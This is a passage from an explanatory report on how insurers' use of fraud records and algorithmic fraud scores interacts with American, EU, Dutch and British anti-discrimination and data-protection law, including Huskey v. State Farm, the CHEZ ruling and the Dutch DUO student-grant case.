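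Prediction should not be the only consideration, because a small fraud might predict later fraud as well as a large one. Someone who added £200 to a claim could reasonably expect their entry to be kept for less time than that of the organiser of a crash-for-cash ring. Circumstances may matter too. The Society Pages reports that policymakers wanted exceptions to credit-based pricing for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. Grief does not excuse fraud as it may excuse a missed payment, but it could be a reason to remove the entry sooner.

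Frees and Huang's question about valuable behaviour also applies here. They cite American laws that stop insurers from penalising victims of domestic violence, partly because victims might otherwise avoid getting medical care or calling the police. Likewise, an insurer that wants people to correct inflated claims should not give someone who owns up before payment the same five-year entry as someone who keeps lying.

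Many past offenders already have a second chance because nobody caught them, which is one answer to honest customers who may object that second chances cost them money. In the example of unequal scrutiny, most offenders in group A kept a clean record this way, and an expiry date would give one to the offenders who were caught.

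## American law: disparate impact and unfair discrimination

An American insurer that investigates one racial group more often than another may have to defend itself under two kinds of law. State insurance law forbids "unfair discrimination", which usually means treating customers differently when they present the same risk. Disparate-impact law forbids a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more, unless it serves a valid purpose that the company could not achieve in a less discriminatory way. Using a fraud record that predicts losses well could therefore comply with state insurance law and still violate disparate-impact law.

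### Actuarial justification

Every American state lets insurers set prices and choose customers by risk, and many states require it. In a 2024 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois calls this "fair" discrimination because it treats people with similar risks similarly. Discrimination becomes unfair when an insurer charges people in the same risk group different rates with no basis in cost. An insurer therefore needs an actuarial justification, which is evidence that a factor corresponds to a real difference in expected cost or risk.

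In an earlier example, a past offender whom the insurer never caught again cost it £140 a year more than other customers did. A surcharge of about £140 would then be actuarially justified, even if past offenders were three times as common in group B as in group A, because the test compares each customer's price with that customer's expected cost and ignores the groups' averages. A surcharge of £300 would be hard to justify, as would a £140 surcharge for an unresolved suspicion if the insurer's data covered only people with convictions.

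Illinois also specifically bans racial discrimination by insurers. Judge Virginia Kendall quotes the ban in the same court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), her ruling in Huskey v. State Farm. The ban applies to people "of the same class or of essentially the same hazard". An insurer could argue that customers with and without a fraud record belong to different classes, so it need not treat them alike.

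States can also bar insurers from using a factor even if it predicts losses. Texas, for example, stops home insurers from holding an earlier mould claim against an applicant once the owner has had the damage properly repaired and inspected. That limit applies to ordinary claims history and decisions about cover, so it would not prevent a claims handler from looking up a fraud record.

Actuarial justification is a poor fit for claims handling. Pallmeyer lists claims processing, marketing and payment among the parts of the business that involve no actuarial decisions. States regulate claims handling through separate rules. In Illinois, an insurer must try in good faith to settle a claim promptly and fairly once it is reasonably clear that it owes the money. An old fraud record might justify asking for receipts, but not keeping the claimant waiting once the receipts have shown that the claim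 is valid.

This rule protects each claimant separately, so an insurer could follow it in every case and still investigate group B far more often than group A. The state's insurance director enforces the rule. Customers cannot sue under it directly, although another Illinois provision gives them a remedy for "vexatious and unreasonable" conduct.

### The three steps of disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing and in services connected with it. Several federal appeals courts have applied it to home insurance, because lenders rarely finance a home without insurance, though one held in 1984 that the Act does not cover insurers at all. It does not extend to car insurance. In 2015, the Supreme Court confirmed in a case called Inclusive Communities that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development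 (HUD), which administers it, had set out three steps in a 2013 rule:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

For the first step, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the gap between groups, as well as show that the gap exists, so that defendants would not be liable for "racial disparities they did not create". The Court feared that companies would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

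In the original worked example, fraud records accounted for the whole gap between investigation rates of 5.9% and 7.7%. That satisfied conditional parity, but in a disparate-impact case it could help the plaintiff show that a specific policy causes the gap. That policy is the insurer's rule of investigating half of all claims from people with a record.

The insurer could answer that it did not create the difference in records, especially if other companies made the entries. The plaintiff could reply that the insurer chose to rely on those records. That reply is stronger when the insurer made the entries itself, because both the records and the rule are then its own.

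At the second step, the insurer could easily show that preventing fraud is a legitimate interest. It would also need evidence that using a claimant's fraud record helps prevent fraud. Conditional parity isn't such evidence, because an insurer could treat everyone with the same record alike even if the record were useless for preventing fraud.

The third step depends on what the insurer could do instead. Suppose, as before, that investigators find fraud in 10% of the claims they check from people with a record and 3% of the others, and that one in ten people with a record has a conviction. The insurer might apply its rule only to people with convictions and treat everyone else as having no record. Or it might first ask everyone the rule now covers for documents, and investigate only those who cannot produce them. As in the earlier example, suppose 90% of honest claimants and 10% of dishonest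 ones could produce them.

| Rule | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate half of people with any record | 5.9% | 7.7% | 69 |
| Investigate half of people with a conviction | 5.1% | 5.3% | 36 |
| Ask half of people with any record for documents first | 5.1% | 5.2% | 65 |

The rule limited to convictions nearly closes the gap but finds only about half as many frauds, so the insurer could argue that it does not serve the same interest. Asking for documents first narrows the gap just as much and misses only four frauds, so an insurer would find it hard to explain why it started with long investigations. Group B would still receive more requests for documents, but these are a much smaller burden than long investigations.

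In underwriting, the plaintiff would start with a gap in premiums or refusals, and the insurer would offer its actuarial evidence at the second step. Pallmeyer quotes HUD's example of an insurer that, given two equally sound and lawful risk-based practices, picks the one with the greater discriminatory effect. A five-year fraud surcharge might fit this description if a three-year surcharge would match the risk equally well.

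A surcharge can also pass the disparate-impact test but still be unfair discrimination under state law. If fraud records were equally common in both groups, a £300 surcharge for an extra risk of £140 would create no racial gap, but it would exceed the added risk.

### When state law blocks a federal claim

Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law that does not specifically concern insurance cannot "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates insurance. The Fair Housing Act is one of the federal laws limited in this way. The Supreme Court later held that a federal claim can go ahead if it does not directly conflict with state law, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with the state's administrative system.

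The federal appeals court that covers Illinois has reached different results in two discrimination cases against insurers. In 1992, it allowed a redlining claim against a home insurer because the company could identify no Wisconsin law that required or condoned the practice. In 1999, it ruled against customers who challenged a health insurer's limits on AIDS coverage. It held that federal judges would interfere with state regulation if they had to decide whether such limits were "actuarially sound and consistent with state law".

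The 1999 decision is a serious obstacle to a challenge to fraud surcharges, because a judge who asks whether past offenders cost £140 more would be examining actuarial evidence. Other appeals courts have been more willing to examine such evidence. One reasoned that reviewing an insurer's practices no more makes a judge a "super actuary" than reviewing another company's makes a judge a "super entrepreneur".

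State law can also determine whether a disparate-impact claim succeeds. In a Texas case, a federal appeals court accepted that such claims could generally be brought against insurers, but asked the state's supreme court whether Texas law permitted the insurer's practice. The state court said it did, so the federal claim failed. The same fraud surcharge could therefore be open to challenge in one state but not in another. Courts also generally refuse to revise rates that insurers must file with a regulator for approval.

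An insurers' association asked HUD to exempt all risk-based practices from its disparate-impact rule and sued when HUD refused. Judge Pallmeyer upheld the refusal in March 2024 because HUD had explained why it preferred to address conflicts with state law case by case. But she found it plausible that, as the association argued, most disputes over risk-based practices would require courts to assess insurers' actuarial arguments. She cited Huskey v. State Farm to illustrate that claims handling is less exposed to this problem.

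### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, Illinois, filed a claim after hail damaged her roof in June 2021. State Farm took almost four months to approve part of it and paid only for repairs inside the house. Water leaked through the unrepaired roof into her kitchen and two bathrooms. She sued State Farm in December 2022, and a second Black customer, Riian Wynn, joined her the following March. A storm had damaged Wynn's home and that of a white neighbour also insured by State Farm. Both filed claims on the same day, but Wynn's took about three months longer, involved dozens more contacts with staff and led to less coverage.

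The lawsuit also relies on a survey by the polling company YouGov. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2022), the survey covered 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

| | White customers | Black customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Asked for extra documents | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The difference in document requests is the clearest, and would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference in payment times is significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference in contacts is significant only at the 10% level. The contact categories also overlap, since "one to three" and "three or more" both include three.

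None of these figures is an investigation rate. A handler may ask for more documents because the damage is complicated, without suspecting fraud. The complaint does not show whether the survey allowed for differences in claim size, claim type or fraud records.

Still, the survey allows a rough estimate of how common fraud records would have to be to explain the gap. State Farm asked 64% of the Black customers for more documents, compared with 46% of the white customers. If it asked everyone with a fraud record and otherwise treated the two groups alike, at least a third of the Black claimants would need to have a record, even if no white claimant had one. If the true figure for Black customers were 55% instead of 64%, at least a sixth would. Proven fraud is very unlikely to be that common, so State Farm would have to count much weaker entries, such as old red flags, or find other explanations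 for most of the gap.

Huskey and Wynn blame software that separates simple claims from those that need more scrutiny. Their original complaint alleges that State Farm's tools use data that can stand in for race, such as location and voice, as well as historical claims data that already contain racial bias. It describes a FRISS product that gives each claim a fraud score. A score of 50 or less suggests that the insurer can pay quickly, while a high score sends the claim for closer examination. FRISS combines the insurer's past claims with outside information, which can include crime statistics and neighbourhood data.

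The plaintiffs alleged that State Farm used FRISS or similar products, but had no direct proof that it used FRISS. They also made the feedback argument, quoting the Center for Economic Justice: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) objected that the plaintiffs had not identified any algorithm, explained how it favoured white customers or shown that it had affected their own claims.

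### What the court decided

Kendall ruled on 11 September 2023 (some press accounts give the wrong date). At this stage she had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so she decided only whether they described a plausible violation of the law. She allowed one claim under the Fair Housing Act and dismissed two others:

- The surviving claim is under section 3604(b), which covers discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. Kendall held that home insurance can remain such a service after the buyer moves in.
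- Section 3604(a) covers practices that make a home unavailable. Neither woman had adequately alleged that State Farm's delay forced her to leave.
- Section 3605 covers loans and other financial assistance. The appeals court had already held that insurance is no more financial assistance than a loaf of bread bought in a supermarket is "food assistance".

She also dismissed Huskey's request for an order to change State Farm's practices, because Huskey was no longer a customer.

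On the surviving claim, Kendall accepted the survey as plausible evidence of a disparity, further supported by the contrast between Wynn and her neighbour. She found that the decision to use algorithmic tools was a specific enough policy, and that the allegations of bias in such tools, especially in fraud detection, made a causal link plausible. State Farm objected that the survey might lack controls for factors other than race, but she would not assume this flaw just because the complaint did not mention controls.

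She also rejected State Farm's argument that the McCarran-Ferguson Act blocked the case. The company had not shown that Illinois law required or condoned claims handling with racially disparate effects. The allegation that State Farm treated similar customers differently because of race did not appear to require a judgment about actuarial soundness. But she allowed State Farm to raise the argument again if the evidence showed that its liability depended on such a judgment.

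The case has moved slowly since then. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, in February 2024 a judge limited the first phase of discovery (the exchange of evidence) to tools that screen out potentially fraudulent or complex claims. He noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether any such tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The two sides therefore had to identify the tools before examining how they worked. He left statistics on all customers' claims for a second phase.

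The plaintiffs had also sent demands for evidence to several suppliers, including Verisk, which owns the ClaimSearch database. Another judge put these demands on hold in April 2024 while he considered State Farm's objections. In January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to make it hand over more evidence. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, and the Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing, with no decision on whether it can proceed as a class action.

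### How prior fraud could become a defence

The court in Huskey has not ruled on prior fraud history. State Farm could raise that history in two ways if the case reaches company-wide statistics.

The insurer could argue that the plaintiffs should have controlled for fraud history, and that the gap shrinks among customers with the same record. The plaintiffs would probably reply that this control hides the discrimination they allege, because the alleged feedback would also affect the records. The court would then have to choose whether to compare all customers or only those with the same record, much as the South African panel had to choose a comparison when it considered direct payment. Kendall's comment about missing controls does not settle this, since she was only deciding whether the case could continue.

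State Farm could instead accept that its use of fraud records contributes to the gap and defend it as necessary to prevent fraud. It has already said it plans to show a nondiscriminatory business justification if the plaintiffs establish an initial case. It would then need evidence that the records predict fraud, and the plaintiffs could propose alternatives. They argue that testing for bias would be cheap and point to a 2022 State Farm patent that describes how to stop a model from using "undesired factors" when it sets premiums.

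The second defence could also revive the McCarran-Ferguson argument. If the court had to assess the statistics behind a fraud score, State Farm could argue that this is a question of actuarial soundness for state regulators. The plaintiffs could answer that a fraud score estimates whether someone is lying about a loss and does not set a policy's price or limits. The plaintiffs' view seems better because Pallmeyer also treats claims processing as separate from actuarial work, but neither judge was considering fraud scores based on past records.

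Fraud history may have little to do with Huskey's own treatment. According to her complaint, this was her first home insurance claim with State Farm, so the company could hardly have had a record of an earlier false one, though it could have found an entry from another insurer in a shared database. In a class action, however, State Farm's main concern would be the pattern across thousands of customers, many of whom would have longer claim histories.

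The proposed class is broad. It includes Black customers in the six states who had to provide extra documents, had three or more contacts with staff or waited more than a month. The plaintiffs count 134 of the 151 Black people in the survey as potential members. But only 39% of the white customers were paid within a month, so most of them would also seem to meet these conditions apart from race. Being in the class therefore does not show that State Farm treated a particular claim unfairly, and the plaintiffs have to rely on the comparison between groups to show unfair treatment.

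### Federal rules after 2025

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact law. An executive order of April 2025 made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule, including the three steps, and leave the test to the courts. The department had adopted the rule in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that a court blocked before it took effect, and restored the original in 2023.

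HUD had already changed how it enforces the Act. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the department would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) went further in its comments on the January proposal, stating that HUD had announced it would not enforce any disparate impact claims.

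In August 2026, HUD (2026) published a second proposal, which would remove disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding. The Justice Department had made a similar change to its rules in December 2025. The August proposal matters less to private home insurers, but it confirms that the January plan was not yet final. The public could comment until 9 October, according to *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (Williams, 2026).

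Homeowners can still sue, because HUD cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. But without the federal rule that sets the order of the arguments and who must prove what, they would have to rely on earlier court decisions, which vary by region. They could also expect little help from HUD.

Their position may also be less secure because courts now defer less to federal agencies. When the appeals court for Illinois first applied section 3604 to insurers in 1992, it found the text ambiguous and gave "great weight" to a HUD regulation on property insurance. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. It did not overturn earlier decisions that had relied on deference, and HUD's January proposal would not change the insurance regulation. State Farm could still use the 2024 ruling to argue against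 extending the 1992 decision to claims handling.

The government may go further. In July, PRRAC (2026), a civil-rights policy group, reported that the Justice Department had advised the federal employment commission to interpret disparate impact narrowly in employment law. PRRAC also asked whether housing might be next. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil-rights protections remained enforceable. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026). It could encourage claims under state law, which HUD's proposals would not change.

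### Colorado and the insurance commissioners

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, combines elements of both tests. It covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, and of algorithms that rely on such data, in marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims management, and in how health insurers manage and pay for care. An insurer discriminates unfairly if the data correlate with race or another protected characteristic and their use produces a disproportionately bad outcome for that group, beyond what the data's reasonable connection to the insurance practice can justify. An insurer can violate the law without intending this result, but it can defend a difference that reflects real costs.

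The law's examples of outside data include civil judgments and court records, so an insurer that screened claims with conviction data would be using a source the law names. An insurer's own note that it once refused a claim might not count as outside data unless the insurer fed the note into an algorithm that also used outside sources. The law may therefore apply more clearly to the strongest fraud records than to the weakest, although the weakest are more likely to be wrong.

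Colorado's insurance division wrote its first detailed rules for life insurance. Its draft testing rule of September 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups. Insurers could hold constant the type and amount of cover and the applicant's age, sex and tobacco use, but not prior fraud. If approval rates still differed by at least five percentage points, or premiums by at least 5%, the insurer would have had to test which outside data contributed to the gap.

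Such a list determines in advance which explanations an insurer can use. If it included register entries, the insurer in the worked example would pass the first test and never have to examine its data further. If it left them out, the insurer could still use them, but would first have to examine them, for instance with a proxy test. A regulator writing a similar rule for claims would therefore have good reason to keep fraud records off the list until insurers had shown how they made the entries.

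Colorado has a separate rule on how insurers oversee their algorithms and outside data. The state's Division of Insurance first applied it to life insurers and extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Such oversight can reveal that an insurer uses fraud records, but it does not determine how large a racial gap is acceptable.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate their work, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It takes effect only in states that issue it. The bulletin restates that decisions insurers make with AI must comply with existing state laws on unfair trade and claims practices. It calls for each insurer to have a written programme that covers claims handling and fraud detection, including software from outside suppliers.

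The bulletin also encourages insurers to test for errors and bias, but it sets no limit on differences between groups and does not list acceptable control variables. One insurer could control for prior fraud when testing its fraud model and report no gap between groups, while another with the same data could omit that control and report a large gap. To compare the companies, regulators would need to see results with and without that control.

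The commissioners have also developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which twelve states piloted. Its questionnaires help examiners find out where an insurer uses AI, how it controls the risks and what data go into its most important systems. Examiners could use the answers to identify which kinds of past record affect a fraud model's score. To test for bias, they would still need the detailed claims data that consumer groups asked state regulators in 2022 to collect.

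## European and British law on indirect discrimination and fraud data

Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of American disparate impact. An insurer can justify it by the need to prevent fraud, but must prove that the fraud problem exists and that no milder measure would solve it. Data-protection law separately limits who may keep a fraud record, for how long, and what they may do with it.

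### The test step by step

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids a neutral practice that particularly disadvantages people of one ethnic origin, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The leading case on measures against fraud concerns electricity meters.

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, a town in Bulgaria. In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ moved all the district's meters onto pylons, six to seven metres up, because it said people there were tampering with them. In other districts it put them at 1.7 metres. Nikolova believed that CHEZ was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) takes the test in this order:

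1. **Neutral practice.** The practice only has to look neutral. Choosing districts by their record of tampering would qualify, and nobody has to prove a racial motive.
2. **Particular disadvantage.** The practice must affect people of one ethnic origin in considerably greater proportions. The harm need not be serious or obvious.
3. **Legitimate aim.** Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. But a company that relies on past fraud must prove that it happened, show how widespread it was, and explain why the risk is still high. CHEZ had called the tampering "common knowledge", which was not enough.
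4. **Appropriate means.** The measure must be capable of reducing the fraud, as high meters probably were.
5. **Necessary means.** A measure fails if a less restrictive one would achieve the aim. Bulgaria's equality commission said that other electricity companies had brought their meters back down and used different techniques.
6. **Proportionate burden.** Even if nothing else works as well, the harm may be excessive. These meters stigmatised a whole district, although most residents had apparently done nothing unlawful.

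The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges but indicated that CHEZ's practice could not be justified. It also told them to consider whether CHEZ had discriminated directly by choosing the districts because Roma lived there. CHEZ had raised the meters only in Roma districts and, according to the equality commission, had blamed Roma for most of the tampering. The directive has no general defence for direct discrimination, so CHEZ could not have justified a decision based on ethnicity by proving that tampering had occurred.

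Two other parts of the ruling would help claimants against insurers. The directive protects people of any origin who suffer the same disadvantage as the targeted group, so Nikolova did not have to be Roma. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it. Judges must also make sure that a company cannot defeat a claim by withholding information. This would matter to claimants like the Huskey plaintiffs, who did not know what software State Farm used.

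### Investigating everyone with a record

Suppose the insurer in the original worked example now investigates every claimant who has an entry in an industry register, and still checks 5% of the others. The register rule is neutral on its face, but 6% of claimants in group B have an entry, compared with 2% in group A. The insurer therefore investigates 10.7% of group B and 6.9% of group A.

The insurer could reply that the rule does not affect 94% of one group and 98% of the other, which makes the difference look small. The Court's wording supports comparing the people whom the practice does affect, although the difference between the groups in CHEZ was much larger. The insurer could not answer the claim at this stage by showing that it treats everyone with a record alike, because the claimant is challenging the use of the record itself.

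To justify the rule, the insurer would need evidence that people with a record still commit more fraud. CHEZ makes this harder for old entries, because the Court asked why the risk remained high after some 25 years (a figure that does not match the dates it gave for Dupnitsa's meters). An insurer that investigates someone over a four-year-old entry should be able to show that the risk lasts that long.

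A court would also have to consider milder checks. Suppose 10% of the 800 people with a record are making a fraudulent claim. If the insurer first asks all 800 for documents, and honest and dishonest claimants can produce them at the same rates as before, it needs to investigate only 144 people and still catches 72 of the 80 frauds. Group B's members are still three times as likely to be investigated because of the rule, but the gap between the groups' investigation rates falls from 4 percentage points to 0.7. The insurer could object that the milder rule is less effective because it misses eight frauds. The court would then have to decide whether catching those eight justifies 656 more investigations, 648 of them of honest people.

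The insurer's best argument is that a register singles out individuals, whereas CHEZ treated everyone in a district as a suspect. This argument is strong when fraud has been proven, but weak when a suspicion is unresolved or when a woman's only link to fraud is her husband's entry at the same address.

A rule that sends claims to investigators by postcode would be closer to CHEZ's rule. The Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, warns in *Balanceren tussen solidariteit en differentiatie* that postcodes are not neutral. Using them is not automatically unlawful, though. The Dutch equality body, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, found no discrimination in a life insurance product that set premiums by the average income of the customer's postcode area (*Advies aan Dazure B.V. over premiedifferentiatie op basis van postcode*, 2014).

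Some criteria are so closely tied to ethnicity that a court may not accept them as neutral. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025) concerns a Danish housing law that applies to areas where, among other conditions, more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The law may amount to direct or indirect discrimination, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU*. An insurer that used a similar category in a fraud score would run the same risk.

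### Which characteristics the law covers

EU law protects insurance customers much less against some kinds of discrimination than against others. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers more characteristics but has exceptions for insurers.

| Characteristic | EU directives | Britain's Equality Act |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Ban discrimination in insurance, with no actuarial exception | Bans it, with no actuarial exception |
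| Sex | Ban it, and require equal premiums and benefits | Bans it, with an exception for some older contracts |
| Disability | Cover work but not insurance | Bans it, but allows reasonable use of relevant risk data |
| Age | Cover work but not insurance | Bans it for adults, but allows pricing on relevant risk data |
| Religion, sexual orientation | Cover work but not insurance | Bans it |

EU countries can give more protection than the directives require. The race directive does not cover nationality, although a rule about nationality may still discriminate indirectly by ethnic origin.

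Both directives that apply to insurance govern services in general, so they apply to claims handling as well as underwriting. A 2004 directive requires equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but it originally let member states exempt insurers that had accurate data on differences in risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), with effect from 21 December 2012.

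They reasoned that the directive was based on the assumption that men and women were in comparable situations, that its purpose was equal treatment, and that an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. This reasoning did not depend on whether the statistics were right, so actuarial evidence cannot justify a premium based directly on sex in the EU, although it can make a price difference fair under American state law.

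In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, the Court's adviser, Kokott (2010), objected to using sex as a substitute for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right, such as a car's engine size. If men had more fraud records than women, an insurer could defend a fraud surcharge on the same basis, and the proxy test could help show whether the record was more than a stand-in for sex.

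### A fraud profile that failed

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and the agency DUO checks whether they do. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes how DUO chose whom to check until June 2023. A computer gave students risk points for their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Staff then reviewed the list and decided who should get a home visit. A contractor made the visits, and DUO could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

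The scoring did not use ethnicity. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reports that younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents received higher scores. Students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label, and staff selected them for visits six times as often. Researchers found no sign that individual officials did this deliberately. Instructions such as the one to leave out student residences may have contributed to the disparity.

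DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, so researchers could test whether the criteria predicted misuse. Age and education did not predict it well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and for students in higher education. Age and education therefore failed the requirement of appropriate means, without any need to weigh their benefits against the harm.

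The minister concluded that the indirect discrimination was unjustified, partly because DUO had not based the selection on validated research or properly evaluated and corrected it. On 29 October 2024, the Overijssel District Court ruled in one student's appeal that the discriminatory selection had made the evidence unlawful. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. The Dutch data-protection regulator also found no objective justification for the criteria and, according to Computable, concluded that they involved direct discrimination.

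The government decided to reverse every penalty from this process since 2012. This affected about 10,000 students and would cost more than €47 million, not counting administration. The minister accepted that some of the money would go to students who had cheated. In Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a later minister accepted that the state was liable for damages and announced offers of €2,000 plus interest to each penalised student. About 12,000 others, whom investigators had visited but DUO had not penalised, would get €500 each.

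In the student's case, the court excluded DUO's evidence because of how DUO had chosen whom to check, regardless of whether the student had cheated. An insurer's fraud record could have the same flaw if it resulted from biased screening. But the ruling concerned a public agency, and Dutch civil courts are more willing to admit unlawfully obtained evidence, so a private insurer might still be able to use its record.

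### When a fraud entry counts as criminal data

Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. Only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of convictions.

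A conviction falls under this rule, and an insurer's own finding of fraud can too, because it is an accusation of a crime. Dutch courts treat entries in the financial industry's shared register as criminal data, and insurers need a licence from the data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to exchange them. The regulator licensed more than 160 banks, insurers and other institutions in 2021, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Authorization for financial institutions to share info on fraud* (2021). Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 expressly covers alleged offences and allows members of anti-fraud organisations to share such data when necessary to prevent fraud.

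A red flag or a high fraud score is usually not an allegation of an offence, so it is more likely to count as ordinary personal data. The insurer still needs a legal basis for keeping it, and preventing fraud can be a legitimate interest. If a handler changes "unusual invoice" to "suspected fraudster" in the file, the stricter rule for criminal offence data may apply.

The GDPR also gives people rights over either kind of entry:

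- **Notice:** a company that gets data about someone from another source must normally tell them within a month. It can wait if telling them would seriously impair an investigation.
- **Correction:** people can have inaccurate data corrected and unlawfully held data erased.
- **Retention:** a company may keep data that identify someone only for as long as it needs them.
- **Automated decisions:** a computer alone may not make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the decision.

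Refusing a claim would count as a significant decision. Asking for one more receipt probably would not, while a nine-month investigation might. The rule may still apply if an employee gives the final approval. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier's fraud score that claims handlers nearly always follow.

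### Challenges to the Dutch register

Dutch insurers made 3,567 entries in the shared External Referral Register in 2024, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *CBV Factsheet* (2025). Before each entry, the insurer has to decide that warning other companies matters more than the person's privacy. Kifid, the complaints body for financial services, ruled on twelve disputes about fraud and these entries that year. Four led to removal, one to a shorter entry and seven to no change.

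The customers won at least something in five of twelve cases. This share does not measure the register's error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to complain, and many others may not know how to complain.

In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025-0199* (2025), the insurer a.s.r. had accused a customer of staging a car theft. Kifid found that a.s.r. had not proved fraud. The insurer had to delete the customer's details from four records, including the shared register, and withdraw its report to the industry's fraud centre. It also could not charge the customer for the investigation. If a.s.r. had corrected only the shared register, its own staff could still have found the accusation in its internal files.

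An accurate entry can also be unlawful because it lasts too long. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2024-0001* (2024), the appeals committee rejected an appeal by the bank ABN AMRO against an earlier decision about the length of a customer's entry. The committee held that each case needs its own balancing of interests. The maximum of eight years can be proportionate, but a company cannot treat it as the normal starting point.

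The Verbond van Verzekeraars protocol of 2026 leaves each institution legally responsible for the entries it makes, even when others search them. A customer who finds a wrong entry should therefore complain to the company that made it, since the company that refused the application may have seen only a match.

### The AI Act and insurance

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. As Funds Europe notes, these include AI that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include car and home insurance or claims handling, and its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

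The high-risk duties for insurers were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for the list that includes life and health insurance is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

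From then on, a life insurer that feeds fraud records into a pricing model will have to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The model's developer will have to examine the training data for bias. Neither duty under the Act will apply when a car insurer uses the same records to choose claims for investigation, although a long investigation can hurt an honest customer more than a slightly higher premium. Equality law and the GDPR still apply in both cases.

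The amendments may also make the proxy test easier to run, because it needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing data to detect certain kinds of bias. An insurer would still have to check that its own test met the conditions.

In an August 2025 opinion for national supervisors, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), explained how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk class, including those used in claims management and fraud detection. The consultancy iason summarises the fairness principle as a duty to use AI in line with customers' interests and to avoid discriminatory practices. Insurers should match their controls to the possible harm, so a model that can delay a claim for a family's only car by months should get closer scrutiny than one that sorts invoices.

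The opinion creates no new legal test for indirect discrimination and sets no threshold for an acceptable gap between groups. During the consultation, the European actuaries' association, AAE (2025), pointed out that AI in non-life claims settlement can have "life-altering financial consequences" and asked for guidance on whether such systems needed stronger governance.

### The British test and its exceptions

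Britain's Equality Act uses much the same test as EU law. DavidsonMorris' *Indirect Discrimination UK* (2026), a guide for employers, lists four elements that also apply to services: a practice applies generally, it disadvantages a group, it disadvantages the claimant in the same way, and there is no proof that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

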